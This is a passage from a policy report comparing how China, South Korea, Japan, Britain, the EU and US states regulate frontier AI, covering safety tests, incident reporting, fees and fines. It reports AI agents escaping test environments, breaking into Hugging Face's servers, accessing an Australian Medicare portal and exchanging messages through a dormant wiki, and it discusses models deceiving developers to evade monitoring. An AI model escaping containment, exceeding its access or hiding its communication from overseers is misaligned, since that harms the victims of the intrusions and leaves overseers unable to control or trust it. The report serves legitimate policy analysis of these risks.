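The tests look for 31 kinds of risk. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", ranging from inciting subversion to spreading pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial misconduct such as copyright infringement, and seven concern harm to other people's rights. The remaining two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

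Suppose Yunhe's model helps untrained volunteers with the simulated laboratory task as much as Larkfield's does. None of the tests in the table measures that. A direct request for help with a pathogen could count as asking for content prohibited by law, and the model would score well for refusing it. But the tests count all unacceptable answers equally, whether they contain an insult about someone's home province or usable instructions for a weapon. Since Yunhe's model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, several of them could be weapon instructions. The CAC could object anyway, but the pass marks would not require it to.

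The 2024 document mentions catastrophic risks in one sentence. It advises providers to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that may deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on AI's possible use for malware and for biological or chemical weapons. The document attaches no test or pass mark to this advice. The 2025 standard does not repeat the advice in its numbered requirements or its list of 31 risks.

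Some of the ordinary security rules could still reduce severe risks, whatever their original purpose, by making the service harder for criminals to misuse. Yunhe must monitor what users type and suspend those who persistently enter illegal material. It must also inspect the model for backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour) and defend it against attempts to steal data.

It is uncertain how strictly officials apply the standard. The GB/T in its number marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but it is meant to support filing, so a company that ignores it risks having its application rejected. The editors who translated the Standardization Administration of China's text for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, question whether its stricter parts are enforceable when Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace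 models quickly. Passing is also weak evidence that a model will still meet the standard after the developer updates it. The standard requires an internal reassessment after an important update, but the company organises it.

### Internal models and published weights

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Yunhe could therefore train a more capable model, use it to design the next one and never file it. By contrast, SB 53 and the European Act, as the Commission reads it, cover some internal use.

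If Yunhe's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers, as OpenAI's did in July, the Interim Measures would not have governed the test. General laws against hacking would apply to the break-in, but they don't specify how Yunhe should contain a model beforehand.

In August 2025, China's industry ministry and other departments invited comments on proposed rules for ethical review of AI research, according to Mondaq. Some projects, including research on highly autonomous decision systems, would need a second review by outside experts after passing the first. This requirement would depend on the type of research rather than on whether the public can use the result, so it could apply before a model is released, and even to a model that Yunhe keeps for itself.

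The focus on services also causes a problem when developers publish a model's weights, as most leading Chinese companies do, because anyone can then download and change the model. The CAC can suspend Yunhe's own chatbot but cannot recall the copies. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in August Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the controls of an isolated test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Open weights also have benefits. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to analyse the July break-in after more restricted American models proved less useful.

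### The amended Cybersecurity Law

China's Cybersecurity Law, which underlies much of this system, gained an article on AI when amendments took effect on 1 January 2026. In the new Article 20, the state promises to support AI research, training data and computing power, and encourages the use of AI for cyber defence, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The article does not oblige Yunhe to do anything. The research group Concordia AI also concluded in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that the clause introduced no new legal requirements.

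Other amendments may affect developers more. They raise the fines for network operators that neglect cybersecurity, and the Interim Measures rely partly on this law's penalties. Previously, foreigners were liable under the law only if they harmed critical infrastructure in China. It now covers any overseas activity that endangers the country's cybersecurity, and allows sanctions if the consequences are serious. If one of Larkfield's agents escaped and disabled a Chinese hospital's computers, the authorities might freeze the company's assets in China. This gives Larkfield a reason to be careful, but the law doesn't require its models to pass any test.

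### China's frontier-risk framework

Chinese officials do consider catastrophic risks, although the filing tests don't cover them. Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces this concern through two versions of a national AI safety framework. According to the September 2024 version, a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The September 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. An expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that the principle addressed threats to human survival.

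This framework is guidance. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the second version as a statement of how the country's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks, not a binding regulatory document. Its counterpart in California would be a state report on AI policy rather than SB 53. A third version appeared in September 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. China Daily reports that 17 Chinese developers have made safety commitments, which are also voluntary.

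Guidance can become rules in China. The filing tests, for example, began as a technical document in February 2024 and became a national standard the following year. The same may happen with AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. According to The Standard, the policy requires developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and block improper behaviour by agents and to recover from it. A duty to improve is hard to enforce because a company can claim to have met it after only a slight improvement.

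China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which could make the duty more precise. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, says it would be the first such standard in the world. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a separate report that proposes eight standards for agents, six of them for the next year or two. The report deals mostly with everyday failures such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but also mentions limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. If the mandatory standard required developers to show that they can stop a misbehaving agent within a set time, China would have a binding rule on one part of the loss-of-control problem. The Interim Measures' exemption for internal use might still matter, depending on whom the new standard covers.

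China is further from passing a broader AI law. A senior foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that the country was speeding up research into AI legislation, and Chinese experts have published their own draft laws.

### Export licences for the largest models

In October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed to license exports of frontier AI technology. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would be covered if it used at least 10^26 FLOP in training, had at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), or ranked among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety. A company would need a licence to transfer such a model's weights, source code or training methods abroad.

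The draft uses three criteria because compute alone would cover no released Chinese model. The largest Chinese training runs are estimated at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the compute threshold. Four released Chinese models have more than 2 trillion parameters. Chinese companies are short of chips and often build models that activate only a fraction of their parameters for each task, which keeps training compute low relative to size. The ranking criterion could cover many more models, especially since the draft names no ranking body and different rankings disagree.

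The ministries allowed a month for comments on the licensing rules, but a binding interim duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately. The licensing rules would also be binding, and officials could refuse licences.

It is less clear whether the export controls would make AI safer. The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models as primarily a way to protect intellectual property, and their design supports that view. Yunhe could offer a dangerous model to millions of people in Shanghai without an export licence, but would need one to transfer a harmless model of the same size to a foreign buyer. The draft also exempts technology that is already public, and The Straits Times reports that exports involving open-source AI could receive automatic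 licences. ChinaTalk points out that companies therefore have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, which would put the models' weights beyond anyone's control.

### South Korea's law for the largest models

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the European model. Most of it concerns transparency and high-impact uses, but Article 32 imposes safety duties on developers of models trained with compute above a set threshold. The implementing decree puts that threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the same as California's. The decree also sets conditions about how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights.

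A developer that meets these conditions must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the model's life cycle. It must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Article 32 thus requires developers to reduce risk, which SB 53 does not. None of these duties requires a developer to spend a set amount or share on safety.

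The ministry initially held that no model, Korean or foreign, met all the conditions. Larkfield's second model, trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, exceeds the compute threshold, but Larkfield could argue that it fails another condition because its technology is no longer the most advanced or its risks are not serious enough. A developer would have to settle with the ministry whether the article applies, since the compute figure alone does not decide it. If training runs keep growing, the ministry will find it increasingly hard to maintain that the article applies to nobody.

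The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year on fines, so it could begin to impose them in January 2027 at the earliest. After that, if a developer neglected Article 32, the ministry would first investigate and order it to correct the problem, and could fine it if it disobeyed the order. Foreign companies above a certain size that have no office in South Korea must appoint a local representative for the ministry to contact. At the end of 2026, Article 32 imposes a duty similar to Article 55 of the European Act, but the ministry has not identified any model to which it applies.

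### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. Its purpose is to promote AI research and use. The Act sets up a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and requires the government to adopt a national plan for AI.

Japan's AI Act requires companies that develop or provide AI to cooperate with government measures. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give companies guidance and advice. The Act contains no penalties, and it sets no tests for frontier models and no minimum for safety spending. If Larkfield released its biology model in Japan without safeguards, officials could ask it for an explanation and advise it to add them. They might also name the company publicly, which can hurt a business that wants Japanese customers or government contracts. But Larkfield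 could ignore the advice without sanction under the Act.

The duty to cooperate therefore passes the first test of a binding obligation but fails the fourth. Supporters of this approach can point out that Japan's existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, still apply. They can also argue, as defenders of SB 53 do, that evidence should come before stricter rules. But Japan will gather less evidence than California, because the Act doesn't require developers to publish safety frameworks or report their test results.

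### Britain's tests by agreement

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced public bodies for testing frontier models, but no law requires developers to use it. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and for behaviour that might let a model escape human control.

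The institute tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. Suppose Larkfield gives it two weeks with a new model, and its scientists find that the model makes the laboratory task much easier. They can tell Larkfield and suggest safeguards, but they cannot order the company to add them or delay the release. Larkfield would also break no law by withholding its next model from the institute. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand access under Article 92. The institute can test an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 without the developer's agreement, but only once the weights are available for anyone to download.

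Companies have reasons to cooperate anyway. The institute may find a flaw that their own staff missed, and a refusal would look bad if the model later caused harm. These incentives are weakest when a company expects bad results and is in a hurry to release.

At a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. SB 53 later made part of this promise law for the largest developers it covers, but no British or Korean authority can enforce the promise itself.

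The Labour government said in July 2024 that it would seek legislation for the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a frontier AI bill by autumn 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since emphasised international action. He wants world leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026).

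The newest British commitments are the ten Dumfries House Principles, launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026. King Charles III had brought AI companies together in Scotland that September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, led the talks that followed. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among those that helped develop the principles. The principles say that prudence at the frontier is common sense, that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and that decisions to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care, must remain with humans. They also call for international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, AI that copies itself and attacks on critical systems.

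Reports differ on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes them as signatories and says it is unclear whether the principles are binding. Freedom Bunker reports that the companies agreed to the text but that none formally signed it. The launch announcement in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) says that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system", and signing such a document would not create a duty that a British authority could enforce. Freedom Bunker also reports that the principles have no enforcement or reporting requirement. A search of these accounts found no amount or share for companies to spend on safety.

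The principles may still be useful in drafting a later agreement, because the companies have now accepted that some capabilities need international limits. But the principles leave out the hardest part, which is how to decide when a model has crossed a limit. Larkfield could endorse a red line on biological weapons and still maintain that its model, which helps a quarter of volunteers complete a simulated task, is far from crossing it. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said that engineers still had to put them into practice by deciding who is accountable, testing systems and being ready to intervene.

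### Other countries

Vietnam and Kazakhstan have general AI laws that can apply to a service built on a general-purpose model, but neither is designed around frontier developers. The table shows the positions of Brazil, India and Canada at the end of 2025.

| Country | Legal position | Effect on general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | AI law in force since March 2026 | Covers AI systems according to their risk |
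| Kazakhstan | AI law in force since January 2026 | Covers AI systems according to their risk, and bans some practices |
| Brazil | Senate passed a bill in December 2024; the lower house had not | The bill includes duties for general-purpose models |
| India | Government guidelines issued in November 2025 | Voluntary |
| Canada | A federal AI bill lapsed in January 2025 | A voluntary code for advanced generative AI |

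## Incident reporting: what must be reported, to whom and how fast

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to notify an authority, within a set time, when certain defined harmful or dangerous events happen. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California was the only one of the three states whose law had taken effect, and a state official concluded that the break-in was not serious enough to require a report.

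### What counts as an incident

The three states share one definition of a "critical safety incident". The text of SB 53 in AGORA lists four kinds of event:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if someone dies or is injured as a result;
2. "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
3. a developer's "loss of control of a frontier model", if it kills or injures someone;
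4. a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such deception and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Deception of the developer is the only type of incident that must be reported before any harm occurs. If spies copied the weights of Larkfield's best model and kept them for later use, Larkfield would not have to report the theft under these laws unless someone died or was injured as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk must be reported only if it exceeds 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

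The European AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly. It covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to even one death, serious harm to someone's health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of Union rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A leak of a million people's medical records, which would probably not count in California, could count in Europe because data protection is a fundamental right there. Signatories to the Code of Practice also commit to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, so a signatory would have to tell the AI Office about the spies.

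Article 73 of the Act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems such as recruitment software, and those reports go to national authorities, as A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains.

### Deadlines and the start of the clock

| Law or code | Reportable event | Clock starts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police |
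| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same | Developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | DIGIT; for the 24-hour notice, as in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same | Developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; for the 24-hour notice, as in California |
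| EU, AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU, Code of Practice | Serious incident or serious cybersecurity breach | Company becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office |
| China, Interim Measures | Illegal content | Provider finds the content | No fixed number of hours | The responsible authorities |
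| China, general cybersecurity rules | Larger network incidents | Operator learns of the incident | 4 hours for most operators, 1 hour for critical infrastructure | For most operators, the provincial internet regulator |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 32 | Safety incidents, which the developer must monitor and respond to | Not specified | None in the article for single incidents | Ministry of Science and ICT, which receives the results of this work |

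When a reporting deadline starts running can matter more than how long it is. Suppose a Larkfield engineer reads logs on 3 March that strongly suggest a reportable incident, and the company's internal inquiry confirms it on 20 March. In Illinois the report is due on 6 March. In California, Larkfield could argue that it discovered the incident only when the inquiry ended, and that the report is therefore due on 4 April. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) similarly describes the Californian law as requiring a report only once an incident has definitely happened. Governor Hochul had proposed the same rule for New York, but legislative leaders secured the 72-hour deadline and the test of reasonable belief.

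The final text from the New York State Senate requires a report within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred "or" within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one did. Larkfield might claim that this wording lets it choose the later date. A court would probably reject that claim, because reasonable belief normally comes before a formal determination, so the second test would have no effect if developers could choose the later date. The Illinois General Assembly avoided the problem by using only the reasonable-belief test.

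The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident. If one of Larkfield's agents got out of control and switched off the patient alarms in a hospital, the law, read literally, wouldn't require a report within 24 hours while the patients were only in danger, unless the agent had also deceived Larkfield in the way the definition describes. Once a patient is injured, the event becomes a critical safety incident, and the rule applies if others are still at risk.

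A federal rule could change who receives the reports. All three states let officials designate a federal reporting standard that is at least equivalent to their own, and a developer that follows it also meets the state requirement. California would not require a copy of the reports. New York would require one at the same time as the report goes to the federal authorities, and Illinois would accept only a federal standard that also requires independent audits.

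### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's investigators traced the agents' activity to 9–13 July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the models were its own, in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

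Nobody reported any deaths or injuries, and Hugging Face said that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, so deception was the only possible basis for a report in California. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills, which is arguably different from testing whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exception for tests might not have applied. But California would have required a report only if the agents had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. On his reading, New York and Illinois would not have required a report either, even if their laws had been in force, because they use the same definition.

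Whether OpenAI had to report the incident in Europe depends on two disputed points. The first is whether the Act covers models in testing, which is also disputed for its other duties. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, reads the reporting duty as tied to market access. That argument is weaker if a released model took part. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes one released and one unreleased model, but OpenAI later said that several models were involved and that the main one was an internal research model. The second point is whether the damage was serious enough. A break-in that exposed five datasets may not meet the Act's definition, but it fits the cyberattack category much better in the Code, which OpenAI has signed.

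If every rule had applied, the reporting periods would have started by 21 July. OpenAI would then have owed reports to New York and Illinois by 24 July, to the AI Office under the Code by 26 July and to California by 5 August. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment before the attack. An ignored sign might have started the periods earlier under a test of reasonable belief, but a missed sign would not have, because OpenAI would not have learned anything from it.

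OpenAI briefed the European Commission before disclosing the incident publicly, according to The Financial Express, a Bangladeshi newspaper. None of the laws' incident-reporting provisions for frontier models requires a developer to tell the victim. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened.

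Access to a health portal is not in itself a critical safety incident, even if the records are sensitive. None of the three state laws would have required a report without an injury, vast property damage or deception of OpenAI that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The European Act is also a poor fit, because its clause on fundamental rights refers to obligations under Union law, which do not generally protect patients in Australia. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches might have covered the incident, depending on what the agents did and whether the Code applied to the model they ran on. The Chinese and Korean rules would hardly have helped, because the portal was not a Chinese network and the Korean ministry had not identified any model as subject to Article 32.

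Even if the incident had met every definition, no reporting period would have begun in June, because OpenAI did not yet know about it. If the company had learned of it on 31 August, the last possible day, a report would have been due by 3 September in New York and Illinois and by 5 September under the Code. A first report on 10 September would have missed both deadlines. It would have met California's 15-day limit only if OpenAI had learned of the incident on or after 26 August.

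The reports would have gone to officials in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, but not in Australia. New York lets DIGIT pass reports to "other governmental entities", which might include an Australian agency. California's list of possible recipients includes only the federal government and state bodies.

### What officials receive and what the public sees

The American forms are short. California and New York ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Illinois requires the first three in every report, and its form also covers internal use. None of the three states asks for the cause or what the developer will do about it. Developers may send more information later but do not have to.

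European reports must include possible corrective measures. Under the Code, they also cover the chain of events, the resulting harm and the company's response, with updates until the company has resolved the incident. The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal compares this to European data protection law, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a sanction, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

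All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. There are good reasons for this, since a detailed report could show criminals how to repeat an attack, and a company may be more candid if its customers won't read the report. The public will instead get anonymised yearly summaries, starting in January 2027 in California, in January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. Officials may include very little detail in them, because so few companies train frontier models that readers might guess which one an entry concerns. California's first summary could also omit the year's best-known incident, since it covers only critical safety incidents.

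Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer reported an incident "without undue delay". OpenAI filed a report with the Commission about a dormant German wiki that its agents had used to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the incident took place in the spring, but Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when the report arrived.

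Members of the public can report incidents in all three states, so Hugging Face could have filed its own report in California. Officials must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review reports from anyone else.

### Unreported incidents and voluntary disclosure

California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives some idea of how many incidents go undisclosed. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 cases of lost control by 16 November but had told investigators of more than 80. These allegations have not been tested in court, and the larger number does not mean 80 successful attacks. On those figures, the public had heard of at most about a third of the cases. If the rest caused no injuries and involved no deception of the kind SB 53 describes, OpenAI broke no Californian reporting rule by keeping them private.

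The reporting deadline runs from when a company learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its models less closely has less to report. OpenAI took weeks to learn of the Medicare incident. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected an escape on 20 September within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before staff stepped in. California requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, but it doesn't set a minimum level of monitoring.

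In September 2026 OpenAI began to disclose incidents voluntarily. It said that the industry had no established standard for disclosing unintended behaviour during training, testing or use, according to a Reuters report cited by PYMNTS. OpenAI disclosed events that no American law would have required it to make public, including the agents' use of wiki sites to communicate. But it decides which incidents to disclose, when and in how much detail, and it can stop at any time.

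Openness may also put a company at a disadvantage. A developer that discloses 27 incidents looks more dangerous than a rival that discloses none, even if the rival has had more. OpenAI's spokesperson complained to CBS News that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has identified. The suit is mainly about OpenAI's safeguards rather than its disclosures, but other companies may conclude that it is safer to say less. Legally requiring all developers to report the same kinds of incident would remove the advantage of staying silent, if officials could check compliance.

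### What a report can change

Filing a report doesn't oblige a developer to fix anything or to spend money on safety. In the three states, officials can review the report and pass it to other public bodies, but the reporting provisions don't let them order a fix. The European Commission can order one, but only under its separate enforcement powers. After the July incident, OpenAI said it was "investing significantly more" in its ability to step in when models misbehave, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), but this investment was voluntary.

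An incident report can supply evidence for a case under another law, but Bonta had to gather his evidence without one. He announced an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena and sued it in November, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and breached the state's Unfair Competition Law. He wants an injunction and an order making OpenAI remedy the alleged nuisance, so the case could force changes that an incident report cannot. His office said the full extent of the problem was unknown because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If SB 53 had required a report on each loss of control, the state would have had part of this information without a subpoena.

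Public disclosure creates pressure that a confidential report cannot. On 4 September the legislators behind the three state laws, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, responded to the Hugging Face incident by calling on developers to agree on a common pace of development. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they wanted outside bodies to verify the agreement and presented it as a response to the speed of events, not a substitute for legislation.

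The July incident also led OpenAI itself to propose a change in the law. In August it asked California to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for "potential serious incidents". Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's definition of these as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in, and also the Medicare incident if the agents got past a security control and could have exposed patients' records. A monitoring requirement would also weaken developers' incentive not to look for incidents. But in the passage Engadget quotes, OpenAI asks only for monitoring, so the legislature would still have to require developers to report what they find.

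New York might be able to require more incident reports without a new statute. The RAISE Act says DIGIT may consider requiring further reports, and gives information after a critical safety incident as one example. The list of examples is open-ended, so DIGIT could also try to require reports on less serious incidents. A developer could object that the legislature had already decided which incidents must be reported.

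## What existing laws make developers pay: compliance costs, fees and fines

The laws described so far cost frontier developers money in three ways. Developers pay employees, testers and auditors to do what the rules require. In New York and Illinois, large developers must also pay a share of the regulator's costs. A developer that breaks a rule may have to pay a fine. None of these payments sets a minimum for safety spending, because the laws set no amount for compliance, the regulator's share goes to the state, and a developer that follows the rules pays no fine.

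### The cost of complying

A search found no official or scholarly estimates of what a frontier developer spends to comply with the European, Californian, New York or Illinois rules. The trade group CCIA estimates that preemption would save $600 billion, but most of that is extra tax revenue, and the estimate does not isolate developers' costs.

National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, describes who has to do the compliance work but doesn't estimate its cost. Lawyers write a memorandum on whether the law covers the company, which means counting training compute and the revenue of affiliates. Safety, engineering and security staff prepare the safety framework, and someone has to be responsible for each commitment in it. The incident team needs backup staff, since a 72-hour deadline can fall over a weekend. Someone also has to keep records of tests and approvals in case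 the state asks for them. The guide suggests running a simulated incident to check that employees recognise a reportable event.

As a rough calculation, suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, employs ten people on compliance at $400,000 each, pays outside specialists $2 million per model to test whether its two new models could help with biological weapons, and pays $1 million for the Illinois audit. The total is $9 million, or 0.45 per cent of its $2 billion research budget. If its framework also commits it to outside tests for cyberattacks and loss of control at the same price, testing rises from $4 million to $12 million and the total to $17 million. Either framework could satisfy the three state laws, so the company largely decides how much it spends.

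Only part of that money would be a cost of the law. Most large developers published frameworks and tested their models before SB 53, so an estimate should count only what they would not have done anyway. Adding separate estimates for each state would also overstate the cost. National Law Review's account of the Illinois law advises companies to build one compliance framework for all three states, and Larkfield can use the same biology test in each of them and in Europe.

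Stricter duties would cost more, but they need not specify an amount of spending either. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down a model. Larkfield would need engineers to build the controls and rehearse using them. Its costs would depend on how many data centres run the model and how quickly the shutdown has to work.

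A spending amount could become enforceable under the state laws only if a developer committed to it in its own framework. If Larkfield promised in its framework to spend at least $50 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk and then spent $30 million, California's Attorney General could sue it for failing to comply with that framework. But Larkfield would have chosen the amount itself and could lower it by revising the framework.

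### Fees that pay for the regulator

New York and Illinois both charge large developers for supervision. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the RAISE Act amendments, has the Department of Financial Services divide the cost of administering the law among these developers "in pro rata shares", which can include indirect costs. The Illinois General Assembly adopted a similar rule, under which each large developer pays its share of the emergency management agency's estimated costs for the year. SB 53 contains no fee for developers, and the European Union funds the AI Office from its ordinary budget.

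Neither state's law specifies an amount. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that New York's budget sets aside $10.4 million to implement the RAISE Act, for computer systems and a supervisory team. If the state recovered all of this from eight developers in equal shares, each would pay $1.3 million. The Act does not specify what the "pro rata" shares are based on. If the department based them on revenue, a company with half of the group's combined revenue would owe $5.2 million. Some of the budget may cover one-time set-up costs, while the payroll may grow. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Governor Hochul announced the first full-time employee of DIGIT, the office responsible for the Act, only in September.

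The same department already bills companies that hold its virtual-currency licence. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*, they pay four quarterly estimates, and a final calculation at the end of the year corrects any difference. Under the same system for AI developers, Larkfield might pay $325,000 a quarter and get a $100,000 credit if its share of the actual costs came to $1.2 million. Illinois's law, by contrast, lets the agency add past deficits to the next bill but doesn't mention surpluses, and it makes fees non-refundable unless otherwise indicated.

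In both states, a large developer that fails to file its disclosure statement, or leaves false information in it uncorrected, risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year. If it doesn't pay its share on time, the regulator can also levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed". It is unclear from the wording whether the company would then pay its share once or twice. The Attorney General's larger fines might also apply, because they cover failure to transmit a required document, and a disclosure statement is arguably one.

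The fee arguably supports safety, because officials who read frameworks and follow up on incident reports may prevent harm that a developer would have missed. But the fee depends on the office's running costs, so a developer cannot reduce it by making its models safer, and it does not fund safety work inside the company.

### The maximum fines

The table gives the highest fines in the laws as enacted. The South Korean figure comes from the AI Basic Act's article on fines. China's Interim Measures specify no amount and refer to other statutes, so the table lists two of those statutes. Dollar equivalents are approximate.

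| Law | Maximum fine | What can lead to it | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | A missing or deficient document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a breach of the developer's own framework | Attorney General, through a court |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same breaches | Attorney General, through a court |
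| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same breaches, or failing to have the independent audit | Attorney General, through a court |
| European Union, AI Act | 3 per cent of the preceding year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A breach of duty, an ignored request or a misleading answer | European Commission |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 30 million won ($20,000) | Disobeying an order to correct a breach | Ministry of Science and ICT |
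| China, Cybersecurity Law | 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) | The gravest failures of network security | The responsible authorities |
| China, Personal Information Protection Law | 50 million yuan ($7 million) or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover | Serious breaches of privacy | The responsible authorities |

These amounts are maximums, and actual fines may be far lower. The three American states base the fine on the severity of the violation and set no minimum. For a developer with no revenue, the European alternative of €15 million matters most. Osier, the invented start-up with no sales, could face that maximum if it offered its model in Europe. The main penalty clauses in the three states do not cover Osier.

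Fines do not have to fund safety work either. Illinois pays its penalties into an existing fund for the Attorney General's compliance projects. California's enacted law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not reserve penalties for safety research.

Some summaries still give higher maximum fines from earlier bills. The Future of Privacy Forum published its comparison before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, so it lists the original maximums of $10 million and $30 million. SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, would have allowed fines of up to 10 per cent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. If Larkfield had spent $500 million on computing for a model, its first violation could have cost $50 million, which is 50 times the maximum under SB 53.

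Incident reporting in Illinois begins in January 2027 under the enacted text, but National Law Review gives the date as January 2028. A developer that relied on the later date could face a $1 million fine for failing to report an incident in 2027.

### Twelve minutes of revenue

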